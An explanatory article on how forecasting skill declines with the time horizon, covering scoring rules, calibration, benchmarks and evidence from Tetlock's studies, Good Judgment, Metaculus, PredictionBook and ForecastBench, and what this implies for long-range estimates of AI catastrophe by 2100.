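# How forecasting accuracy falls with distance in time, and what that means for estimates of AI catastrophe by 2100

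## What does it mean for a forecaster's edge to shrink with time?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing the available evidence, when no statistical model can do the job alone. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others have collected such estimates from experts and amateurs and scored them against the outcomes. Some people forecast better than others, and most people forecast the near future better than the distant future. This is a problem for estimates about the far future, including those, now common in debates on artificial intelligence, of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe before 2100.

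Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a certain government will fall within a year. By October 2027 at the latest, the outcome is known and she gets a score. After a few hundred such questions, her scores are strong evidence of how accurate she is. Suppose she also gives a 5% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2100. The horizon, which is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome, is now more than seventy years instead of one, and she will probably not live to see a score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT) gathered long-range estimates like this from 169 people. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, whom researchers had picked for their top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions whose outcomes were known within a year or so. We need to find out how much of an edge at one year remains at seventy.

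An older set of forecasts has a milder version of the same problem. In 1997, 34 forecasters estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues describe in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The researchers could score the forecasts for the first two dates, which have passed, but the other two dates are 2047 and 2097.

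### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

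The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. For the same 90% forecast, it is 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it does not. The two rules roughly agree here but differ sharply on extreme forecasts. If she had said 99.9% and been wrong, her Brier score would have risen only from 0.81 to just under 1, while her logarithmic score would have tripled to 6.9. If she had claimed certainty and been wrong, it would be infinite. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting website, notes that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's logarithmic score by 0.009 if she is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. In practice, scorers limit the penalty. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%. Tetlock and colleagues, 65% of whose collected judgments were zeros, changed each 0 to 1% before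 taking logarithms.

Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best average score by stating what she believes. Some plausible rules reward exaggeration instead. If the score were the probability given to the correct answer, someone asked whether a fair die will land on six would average 0.80 by saying 5% but only 0.72 by giving the true probability, one in six.

For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why honesty pays. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, her expected score is

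p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no choice of *f* removes it. The second part comes from being wrong about the probability, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*.

The second part is also very small when both numbers are small, which matters for catastrophes. A forecaster who says 0.1% when the true risk is 1% raises her expected Brier score by less than 1%, but her expected logarithmic score by about 25%. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a starker example, in which an event has a true chance of 10%. A forecaster who declares it impossible gets an expected Brier score of 0.10, and one who says 25% gets 0.1125. Lower scores are better, so the Brier score favours the forecaster who ruled the event out. Under the logarithmic score, that forecaster gets an infinite penalty the first time the event happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts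 using proper scoring rules* (2021) reserves the Brier score for settings where overconfidence is less dangerous, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score wherever the aim is to stop forecasters from missing cataclysms.

### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster can go wrong in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the things she calls 20% likely, about 20% should happen. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. (The word has nothing to do with a question resolving, though the field uses both constantly.) Given a set of scored forecasts, the average Brier score splits exactly into these parts:

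Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty here is the base rate times one minus the base rate, where the base rate is how often events of a given kind happen in a given period.

Suppose three invented forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each answer 100 questions about whether a border will change, and ten of the borders do. Ada gives every border a 10% chance. She is perfectly calibrated, but her resolution is zero because she doesn't distinguish between borders, and she scores 0.09. Ben gives 20 troubled borders a 40% chance each and the other 80 a 2.5% chance each. Eight of his 20 change, as do two of the rest. He is also perfectly calibrated, and separating the riskier borders from the others improves his score to 0.0675. Cleo picks the same 20 borders as Ben but gives them an 80% chance each and the rest zero. Her resolution equals Ben's, but her overconfidence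 worsens her score by more than her resolution improves it, so she scores 0.10, worse than Ada.

At a longer horizon, with the base rate still at 10%, Ben gets worse at spotting which borders will change. Only four of the 20 borders he picks change, along with six of the others. If he adjusts his forecasts to 20% and 7.5%, he scores 0.0875, slightly better than Ada. If he keeps saying 40% and 2.5%, he scores 0.0975 and does worse than her. A forecaster who lowers her confidence as her information runs out will move toward the base rate and do no worse than it, while one who stays as confident as before can do worse. A shrinking edge can therefore be a loss of resolution alone or a loss of both resolution and calibration, and lowering confidence can fix only the loss of calibration.

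### Three things that people call chance

Whether experts do better than chance beyond some horizon depends on how chance is defined. Metaculus defines it as predicting 50% on every yes-or-no question. Another option is to always predict no change, which amounts to giving every event a probability of zero. A third is to always predict the base rate. If the base rate is 10%, the formula above gives a score of 0.25 for always predicting 50%, 0.10 for always predicting zero and 0.09 for always predicting 10%.

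Some of these benchmarks are much harder to beat than others. Anyone who has noticed that most proposed upheavals do not happen will beat 0.25 without knowing anything about a particular case. Tetlock and colleagues used all three benchmarks. Their ten-year questions about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers had a base rate of about 10%, so the benchmark scores match those in the invented example, at 0.10 for predicting no change and 0.09 for predicting the base rate.

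Metaculus rescales the logarithmic score so that always forecasting 50% earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. On questions with a base rate of 10%, always forecasting 10% would earn an average of about +53. By November 2023, the median score Metaculus had recorded across all kinds of yes-or-no questions was +17.

When events happen nearly half the time the benchmarks crowd together, and a forecaster can pass one and fail another by a whisker. The research organisation Rethink Priorities analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions. The 615 users who had made just one forecast each averaged 0.245, which beats 0.25. But about 41% of the questions that the least active users answered had resolved yes, and a constant 41% would have scored 0.242. These novices were better than chance in the first sense and slightly worse than chance in the third.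 (Picking probabilities at random, as a dart-thrower might, is worse than any of this, at 0.33.)

Even careful writers sometimes confuse an edge over the base rate with an edge over guessing 50%. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes "base rate" as guessing 50% on everything, then compares how far good forecasters beat it in sports and in geopolitics. The two baselines are the same for a match between two teams when nothing else is known, but they usually differ for geopolitical questions. In the post, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat the 50% rule by 0.13. If, say, 35% of the questions resolved yes, forecasting 35% every time would close about a sixth of that gap.

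None of the three benchmarks is the only right one. The base-rate rule is the hardest to match here, but it relies on hindsight. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often borders would change over the next quarter-century, so matching the rule is already an achievement. The no-change rule needs no such knowledge and scores almost as well for rare events. The base rate also depends on which cases the researcher counts. Adding Iceland and Fiji to the list of possible nuclear powers pushes the base rate toward zero and improves everyone's Brier score. Tetlock and colleagues therefore counted only countries with a past or present weapons programme, or a plausible capacity to build a bomb.

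### Skill, and why raw error misleads

Skill is how much better a forecaster scores than a simple rule, and the usual way to express it is the skill score:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ rule's score)

A skill score of 0% means the forecaster did no better than the rule, 100% means perfect forecasts, and a negative score means the forecaster did worse than the rule. Measured against the base rate, Ada scores 0%, Ben scores 25% at the short horizon, and Cleo scores −11%. Measured against a constant forecast of 50%, they score 64%, 73% and 60%, so all three look highly skilled.

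A raw Brier score, by contrast, depends on both the forecaster's skill and the difficulty of the questions. In the PredictionBook data, the average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for forecasts more than five years ahead. Lower scores are better, so the longer-range forecasts scored better. Rethink Priorities thought this was very plausibly a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Forecasts on any one question get worse with distance, but the questions users posed about the far future were probably easier, because many asked whether some striking thing would happen and it mostly did not.

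One remedy is to compare people only on questions they share. Forecasters in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) chose their own questions, so the paper subtracted the average Brier score on each question from each person's score and divided by the spread. This works for ranking people but can't measure decline, because the average forecaster has an adjusted score of zero at every horizon, even those at which everyone is guessing. Measuring how an edge shrinks requires an outside benchmark.

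### On a date, or by a date

Raw error can also rise with the horizon while skill stays where it was, and this happens with one type of question in particular. "Will it rain on 1 June?" asks about the state of the world on a date. "Will it rain at least once before 1 June?" asks whether something will happen by a date. Far ahead, the answer to the first settles at however often it rains on 1 June, and it stays there however much further one looks. The answer to the second climbs toward certainty. Forecasters call this second quantity cumulative risk, the probability that an event happens at least once before a given date. It builds up from the hazard, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. With a constant hazard *h* over *T* years,

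cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − h)^T

so a hazard of 1% a year compounds to 63.4% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues use that example to show two common slips. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%.

The table covers an event with a constant hazard of 2% a year. The four columns on the right give expected Brier scores, and the last column is for a hypothetical forecaster who beats the base-rate rule by 20% at every horizon.

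| Horizon | Cumulative risk | Always 50% | Always "no change" | Always the base rate | Forecaster with constant skill of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 10 years | 18% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 25 years | 40% | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 50 years | 64% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 100 years | 87% | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Her raw error nearly triples between 5 and 25 years, although she has lost none of her skill. Everyone's error rises over that period because the base rate moves toward 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. The base rate passes 50% at about 34 years, and by 100 years her error has halved without any improvement in her skill. By then the no-change rule, which was nearly unbeatable at five years, performs very badly.

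Real questions show the same pattern over the time spans observed so far. On the border questions that Tetlock and colleagues set in 1997, the base rate of change was 10% over 5 years, 13% over 10 and 23% over 25, and the Brier score of the base-rate rule rose from 0.09 to 0.11 to 0.17. The rule's error nearly doubled, although it involves no judgment. To find out whether the human forecasters also got worse relative to the rule, we have to compare their 25-year results with the rule's 25-year score.

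Cumulative questions are in one respect easier than questions about the state of the world on a given date. A forecaster doesn't need to know when the event will happen, only how much risk will build up before the deadline. Tetlock and colleagues compare her to a structural engineer who cannot name the day a house will slide down a hill but can use the slope, soil and foundations to estimate how fast the danger grows. As an example of the harder kind of question, they dismiss naming the president of the United States 25 years from now as far-fetched.

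"Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2100?" is a cumulative question, so its probability cannot fall as the deadline moves out. If the hazard varies from year to year, as it may well do with a changing technology, the forecaster has to compound a different number for each year. The question could resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only when the century ends. Until it resolves, the usual skill score cannot be calculated. Because the catastrophe has never happened, its observed base rate is zero, and the base-rate rule and the no-change rule give the same forecast. That forecast has had no error so far, and the skill score would require dividing by that zero error. Anyone who gives the event more than a zero chance scores slightly worse than that forecast every year until it happens.

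Nuclear war has been in this position since 1945, and the years without one are only limited evidence of how high the risk was. Tetlock and colleagues say nobody can know whether the true risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years would still have been about 28%.

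## How fast does accuracy fall over the first months and years?

Most claims about how quickly forecasting accuracy falls go back to one study, the Expert Political Judgment project, which Philip Tetlock ran from 1984 to 2004. Its main questions concerned outcomes one, three and five years ahead. Later evidence includes far more forecasts, but over shorter periods. It comes from a tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015, and from two websites where hobbyists post public forecasts.

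### Experts, chimpanzees and trend lines

Tetlock questioned 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They included journalists, foreign policy specialists, economists and intelligence analysts, according to *the dismal performance* (2010), a blog post that quotes an account of the project. He asked them questions inside and outside their own fields, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully, whether Quebec would secede from Canada and whether the dot-com bubble would burst.

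A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert rated each from 0 to 10 so that the ratings added up to 10. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Collins gives another example from *Expert Political Judgment*, in which economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The blog post gives a total of 82,361 predictions, while other accounts of the project give about 28,000. The larger total probably includes each of the three ratings separately, which would mean about 27,500 complete forecasts.

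On a question with three possible outcomes, guessing means giving each one-third. Tetlock often compared this to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and on many of his questions the average expert did little better. Extrapolation, which assumes that the recent trend will continue or that the most common outcome will happen again, was harder to beat than guessing. Tetlock and colleagues report that experts had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and macroeconomic indicators. Experts also struggled to predict events in their own fields better than experts from other fields did.

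*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses a chart from Tetlock's book that scores each group on calibration and discrimination (close to what the previous section called resolution). Formal statistical models beat every group of humans by a clear margin, and so did simple extrapolation of each case's own trend, though the source of the gap differs. Among the humans, the best forecasters were those Tetlock called foxes, who knew many small things and distrusted grand theories. The worst were hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big idea and were fairly sure of their own skill, at least over the long term.

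The economist Bryan Caplan thinks it is unfair to compare the experts with a chimpanzee guessing at random. As Collins summarises the objection in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the questions were hard, and the fixed list of answers helped random guessing by leaving out absurd forecasts such as one million per cent growth. If the three growth bands are about equally common in the historical record, someone who knows the whole record but nothing about next year will score the same as random guessing. Caplan thinks the experts would do well on "dumb" questions, where general knowledge rules out most of the answers. Collins adds that Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for the uninformed public, did horribly, and that few retellings mention them. He still thinks extrapolation is the right standard, and by that standard the experts did poorly.

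Both specialists and generalists became less accurate the further ahead they forecast. Tetlock and colleagues say the rate of decline depended on the region, the moment in history and the kind of outcome.

### Where "chance after five years" comes from

The popular version of the finding is that experts are no better than chance beyond about five years. It grew out of Tetlock's own wording in *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with the journalist Dan Gardner. The book explains that beating chance was easiest on the one-year questions, and that accuracy then fell with distance, "approaching the dart-throwing-chimpanzee level three to five years out". A later passage, which Kokotajlo quotes, says expert accuracy declined "toward chance five years out". Tetlock adds there that no evidence shows geopolitical or economic forecasters predicting anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly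 obvious".

Both phrases mean that the experts' accuracy fell toward chance, not that it reached chance, and neither covers what happened after five years. People dropped these qualifications when they repeated the finding, and Tetlock complains in the same book that it had turned into "all expert forecasts are useless". Even careful readers stretched it. Citing the second passage, Kokotajlo writes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years out but much harder to predict five, ten or twenty years out, although the project's main questions stopped at five years.

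Tetlock and colleagues later rejected the idea that the project had shown forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile. They wrote that the project "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". A few small side exercises did ask about 10 and 25 years, but the last of those questions resolved only in 2022. The 2015 remark about ten years therefore described a lack of evidence, though it is easy to mistake for a result.

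A curve of average skill that ends at five years doesn't show how skill changes later or how it differs between topics. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts' skill, measured against guessing, is 15% at one year, 7% at three years and 3% at five. It could reach zero in the sixth year, or stay at 2% for decades if the experts know something durable, such as which kinds of government rarely suffer coups. The 3% could also be an average of 12% skill on a quarter of the topics and none on the rest, so that skill on that quarter had not collapsed at five years.

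The well-known decline in accuracy is measured against guessing. The project supports the conclusion that the average expert's advantage over guessing on a hard set of political and economic questions had become small at three to five years. The average expert often had little advantage over extrapolation, even at shorter range.

### What a superforecaster has proved

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. Typical questions were who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.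 Most questions were about events between a month and a year away.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, analysed the 380 yes-or-no questions, on which 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, with a standard deviation of 80 days. The researchers say the data cannot show how accurate forecasts are several years ahead.

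Within that range, accuracy varied widely between people. Untrained volunteers working alone had an average Brier score of 0.189, trained volunteers working in teams scored 0.136, and superforecasters, the top 2% in each year, scored 0.093. Measured against always saying 50%, the easiest benchmark to beat, their skill was 24%, 46% and 63%.

The differences also lasted, which luck alone would not explain. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and across all forecasters the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65.

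The tournament's best evidence on distance is a comparison that Kokotajlo quotes from *Superforecasting*: superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. In a later seminar, Tetlock said that superforecasters at 400 days were about as accurate as ordinary people at 80. On these figures, superforecasters can look three to five times as far ahead with about the same accuracy. The tournament doesn't show that this ratio holds over longer periods, so it doesn't support the claim that superforecasters see fifteen years ahead as well as other people see five. Kokotajlo warns that the ratio might not hold even for other kinds of questions, since information about the weather is useful for only days while information about the climate is useful for decades.

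Some evidence suggests that people who forecast well at one distance in time also forecast well at others. The project's researchers sorted questions into short, medium and long durations and scored each person on each group. The scores correlated positively, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation. But the organisers could score even the "long" questions before the tournament ended, and most closed within a year.

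Friedman and colleagues also tested how finely forecasters could distinguish probabilities at different distances in time. They excluded 109,240 easy forecasts, which were nearly certain and made in a question's last two weeks, and divided the rest by distance into three equal groups. In each group, rounding the forecasts to coarse categories such as "likely" generally made them less accurate, so even the tournament's most distant forecasts contained detailed information.

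Superforecasters therefore earned that title by forecasting accurately weeks and months ahead. A forecast for 2100 reaches about 350 times as far ahead as the average forecast in these data. Their record may be a good reason to listen to them about 2100, since care and a grasp of probability are useful at any distance, but that reason rests on their character and method, because the scores only cover forecasts up to about a year ahead.

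### Why the public data seem to disagree

Metaculus and PredictionBook are useful for studying longer horizons because anyone can download years of their forecasts. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, uses about 48,000 data points from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook. The PredictionBook data are individual forecasts on 13,356 questions, while the Metaculus data are snapshots of the site's combined forecast on 557 questions. The longest forecast was made just over ten years ahead on PredictionBook and almost four years ahead on Metaculus, but on both sites about half were made within four months of the answer and about three-quarters within a year.

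One can test whether distance hurts accuracy in data like these by pooling all the forecasts, comparing whole questions with each other, or comparing early and late forecasts on the same question. The three methods give different answers. A positive number in the table means that error grows with distance.

| Comparison | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts pooled: correlation of Brier score with distance | +0.02 | −0.02 |
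| Question against question: correlation of Brier score with distance | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Same question, early against late: average rise in Brier score per day of distance | +0.0030 | +0.0025 |

The first two rows are close to zero, and the Metaculus figure in the second row is indistinguishable from noise. Only the third row shows a clear decline. The likely reason the first two don't is that, as Rethink Priorities suspected, questions about the distant future tend to be easier.

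Comparing forecasts on different questions can make five-year forecasts look more accurate than one-month forecasts. Suppose a site has two questions. The first asks whether a finance minister will resign this month. The forecast is 50% a month ahead and 10% a day ahead, and he stays, so the squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01. The second asks whether anyone will walk on Mars within five years. The forecast is 10% five years ahead and 1% one year ahead, and nobody does, so the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0001. The earlier forecast is worse on each question, but the average error is 0.13 on the minister question and only 0.005 on the Mars question.

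Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem, because the difficulty stays the same. A reader who reworked niplav's data by subtracting each question's average error found an effect in the same direction on both sites, although it was very small. However, this method follows a question only while it is open, usually for months, and much of the improvement may come at the end, when the answer is becoming clear. The slopes in the third row are so steep that, extended in a straight line, they would push the Brier score past its maximum of 1 after about a year. They show that people learn as a deadline approaches, but we can't use them to compare the accuracy of forecasts made ten years and one year ahead.

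The data look even less informative about the distance at which forecasts become worthless. niplav fitted curves that rise toward 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, and noted where each curve reached 0.24. One type of curve gave 3.6 years for Metaculus and 18 years for PredictionBook. Another type, fitted to the same forecasts, gave 75 days for Metaculus and less than a day for PredictionBook. Fitting each question separately gave, for both sites, an average of more than 10²⁰ years and a median of about four days. The medians match because many of the fits had identical parameters, which were probably the software's starting values. As niplav says, these numbers don't deserve much trust.

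The target of 0.25 is also doubtful. About 32% of Metaculus questions and 38% of PredictionBook questions in these data resolved yes. Someone who gave that percentage for every question, knowing nothing else about it, would score about 0.22 on Metaculus and 0.23 on PredictionBook at every distance. Their score would never reach 0.24, so by this test they would appear to have forecasting skill at any distance.

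### Expecting too much to happen

The other large analysis of these sites, by Rethink Priorities, found that forecasters expected more events than took place, an error that does seem to grow with distance. The table shows the PredictionBook results by distance. The fourth column is the score the same forecasts would have earned with perfect calibration, and the last is what a 70% forecast becomes after a correction that Rethink Priorities fitted to part of the data.

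| Distance | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if calibrated | Corrected value of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 64% |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 53% |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 54% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 49% |

A 70% forecast made less than a year ahead corresponded to a probability of about 64%, and one made more than five years ahead to a probability closer to 50%. Most of the drop occurs between forecasts of under a year and those in the next range. The correction behind these figures is crude. It turns a 10% forecast made more than five years ahead into a probability below zero, and when Rethink Priorities applied it to the other half of the forecasts, the longer-range results were still not well calibrated. Only 1,369 of the forecasts look more than five years ahead, so the estimate for that range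 is the least certain.

Nobody would notice this from the average score, because the values in the third and fourth columns both fall with distance and the gap between them stays at 0.022 to 0.024. Long-range forecasts contained fewer high probabilities, and a low probability on something that does not happen scores well even if it should have been lower.

Metaculus forecasts show the same bias. The site's combined forecasts were very well calibrated when made within a year of the answer, but for forecasts made earlier, events happened less often than the crowd expected. Because the site is young, a question with a distant deadline could enter the data only if something had settled it early, most often the event itself, so the sample probably contains too many long-range questions that resolved yes. If so, the true overestimate is larger than the measured one.

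Error on Metaculus also rose with distance, from 0.151 within a year to 0.167 and 0.169 in the two longer bands. Many of the 798 questions appear in more than one band, so the bands are roughly similar in difficulty. If 32% of questions resolved yes in every band, skill against the base rate would fall from about 30% to about 22%. The loss would be bigger if fewer of the longer-range questions resolved yes, but this rough estimate suggests that a crowd of hobbyists keeps most of its advantage over the base rate in the second year.

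Rethink Priorities suspects that base-rate neglect is part of the cause. Most PredictionBook questions ask whether a particular event will happen, and forecasters may be reluctant to go below 10% when a plausible event still has years to occur.

### Forecasts by machines

Language models offered a way to get scores sooner. A model whose training data end in 2022 can forecast events in 2023, and researchers can score it immediately because they know the outcomes. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes earlier tests of this kind and their main drawback, which is that a fixed set of questions goes out of date once newer models have trained on the answers. The method is also unsuited to long-range forecasts, because testing a model at ten years would require one trained on no data from the last decade.

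The paper introduced ForecastBench, which regularly puts new questions to people and AI systems and scores their forecasts as the questions resolve. The questions look from a week to ten years ahead, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in pointing out the limits of a test that ranks them against AI systems. One of the benchmark's two types of question uses standard data series, such as the European Central Bank's interest rates. Asking about the same series a week, a year and ten years ahead would keep the type of question the same at each distance, which the hobbyist sites could not do.

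ForecastBench began in 2024, however, so in October 2026 its oldest forecasts are only about two years old. Its rankings of humans and machines use only questions that resolved within that time, which is not much further ahead than the Good Judgment Project's forecasts reached. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 can't be scored until 2034.

Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters have come close to the best humans over the time ranges where forecasts have been scored, and that they are improving quickly. It predicts that within a year or two they will either level off near the best human scores, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or pass those scores by a wide margin. The second outcome would mean that some of the error in human forecasts came from the forecasters rather than from the unpredictability of events, at least for questions about the next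 few months.

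## What happened to forecasts made 10 and 25 years ahead?

The longer-range questions that Tetlock included in the Expert Political Judgment project came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues say the project asked them only sporadically because hardly anyone thought skill could last 25 years. They list small samples, rough measures of expertise and a flawed probability scale among the study's weaknesses. But until they scored these forecasts, the case for long-range skill in geopolitics consisted of anecdotes.

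### The forecasters and their questions

Thirteen people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The candidates ranged from Pakistan and North Korea to Sweden and Brazil, and one entry covered terrorist groups. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether part of a country, such as Canada or Sudan, would break away, or whether the border between two states, such as Russia and Ukraine, would move.

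The researchers identified experts by asking people about their work. In 1988, four of the 13 said that a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, nuclear strategy or proliferation. In 1997, 11 of the 34 counted as proliferation experts and nine as border experts, and someone could be both. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, so the study compares specialists with well-informed outsiders rather than the public.

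Tetlock and colleagues chose the topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. They wanted slow-moving variables with known causes, with 5% to 25% of cases changing over 25 years. The study can therefore show whether long-range skill exists anywhere in world politics, but not how common it is.

Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and chose probabilities in steps of ten percentage points. They were told to answer zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zeros. Someone who believed the risk was 4% therefore gave the same answer as someone who believed it was one in a million. Answering zero when the true probability is 4% worsens the Brier score by an average of only 0.0016, but it can badly distort the logarithmic score.

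Three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists and India only on the first, so five of the 42 proliferation questions had resolved yes at 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions had also resolved yes, seven of them involving Ethiopia, Russia or Serbia. The measured accuracy of thousands of forecasts therefore depends on a handful of historical episodes.

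### How much skill was left

The table gives the average Brier scores, with skill measured against the base-rate rule and calculated from the rounded scores.

| Topic and horizon | Share that changed | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts | Non-experts' skill | Experts' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −50% | 0% |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 33% | 67% |
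| Proliferation, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 20% | 50% |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 33% | 33% |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 36% | 36% |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 12% | 12% |

The first row provides very little evidence. Only one of the 42 proliferation questions had resolved yes after five years, and the scores are so close to zero that the result depends on rounding.

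On proliferation, experts achieved two-thirds of the possible gain over the base-rate rule at 10 years and half at 25. Non-experts' share fell from a third to a fifth. On borders, the two groups scored the same, and their share fell from about a third at 5 and 10 years to about an eighth at 25.

From 5 to 25 years ahead, the base-rate rule's error rose by 0.08 on both proliferation and borders. The proliferation experts' error rose by 0.03 and the border forecasters' by 0.09.

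Because the scores are rounded to two decimal places, the experts' 50% at 25 years could be anywhere from 42% to 57%. Skill on border questions was between 24% and 42% at five years and between 6% and 17% at 25 years, so rounding cannot explain the fall.

The choice of benchmark matters more. The base-rate rule relies on hindsight. Someone without it might have guessed that 10% of the borders would change in 25 years. That guess would have scored 0.19, and the border forecasters would have beaten it by about 21%. Measured against the no-change rule, their skill fell only from 40% at five years to 35% at 25. But the no-change rule becomes easier to beat as more borders change, so this comparison makes the longer forecasts look better than they were.

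Skill on borders is lower under the logarithmic score. The same calculation gives the proliferation experts a skill of about 53% at 25 years, but skill on borders is only about 4%. The scale partly explains the low border figure, because the researchers had to treat every forecast of zero as 1%, including those from people who had privately thought 4%.

The later article *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure based only on the order of the probabilities. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case in which the event happened than to a random case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. On proliferation, experts went from 0.98 at 5 years to 0.97 at 25, and generalists from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both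 groups fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

By this measure the proliferation experts were almost as accurate at 25 years as at five. At the five-year horizon, a government that acted whenever their forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the new nuclear powers, with false alarms on 4% of the other cases. Their Brier score worsened more because it also penalises high probabilities for events that don't happen, and their 25-year forecasts gave one country that did not acquire nuclear weapons more than a 50% chance of doing so.

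By every measure, these forecasters still did better than chance at five years. Their skill at forecasting borders was as high at ten years as at five, and some of it remained at 25, though very little by the logarithmic score.

### Where the experts' edge came from

The average 25-year forecasts for individual countries, combined across 1988 and 1997, show how specialists and generalists differed.

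| Country | Became a declared nuclear power in time? | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (asked in 1988 only) | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

Both groups rated the same five countries as the most likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The generalists gave all five about the same chance, between 46% and 54%, while the experts gave the three that did acquire them more than 70% and the other two much less. The experts' advantage came mostly from distinguishing those three countries from the other two.

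Iran accounts for about a third of the experts' total error at 25 years, more than any other country, and Iraq for about another fifth. These shares are estimated from the published averages and spreads. Even so, the experts were less prone to false alarms than the generalists. Across all horizons, 23% of the experts' forecasts above 50% were for events that did not happen, compared with 45% for the generalists. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected the opposite, because proliferation experts have a career interest in making proliferation look likely.

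The political scientist Paul Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that proliferation is technical enough for outsiders to miss key facts, and that they overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb. That fits the generalists' higher figures for Japan and Taiwan, but it does not explain why they gave lower figures than the experts for India, Pakistan and North Korea. Etel Solingen, whose argument Tetlock and colleagues summarise, thinks that generalists relied on a simple theory in which states in a lawless world sooner or later seek their own bomb. Specialists also considered domestic politics and sanctions, which hold some governments back. The simple theory would flag eight countries that never declared a bomb, and the generalists did give higher figures than the experts for six of them. The differences for the other two, Germany and Iran, were small.

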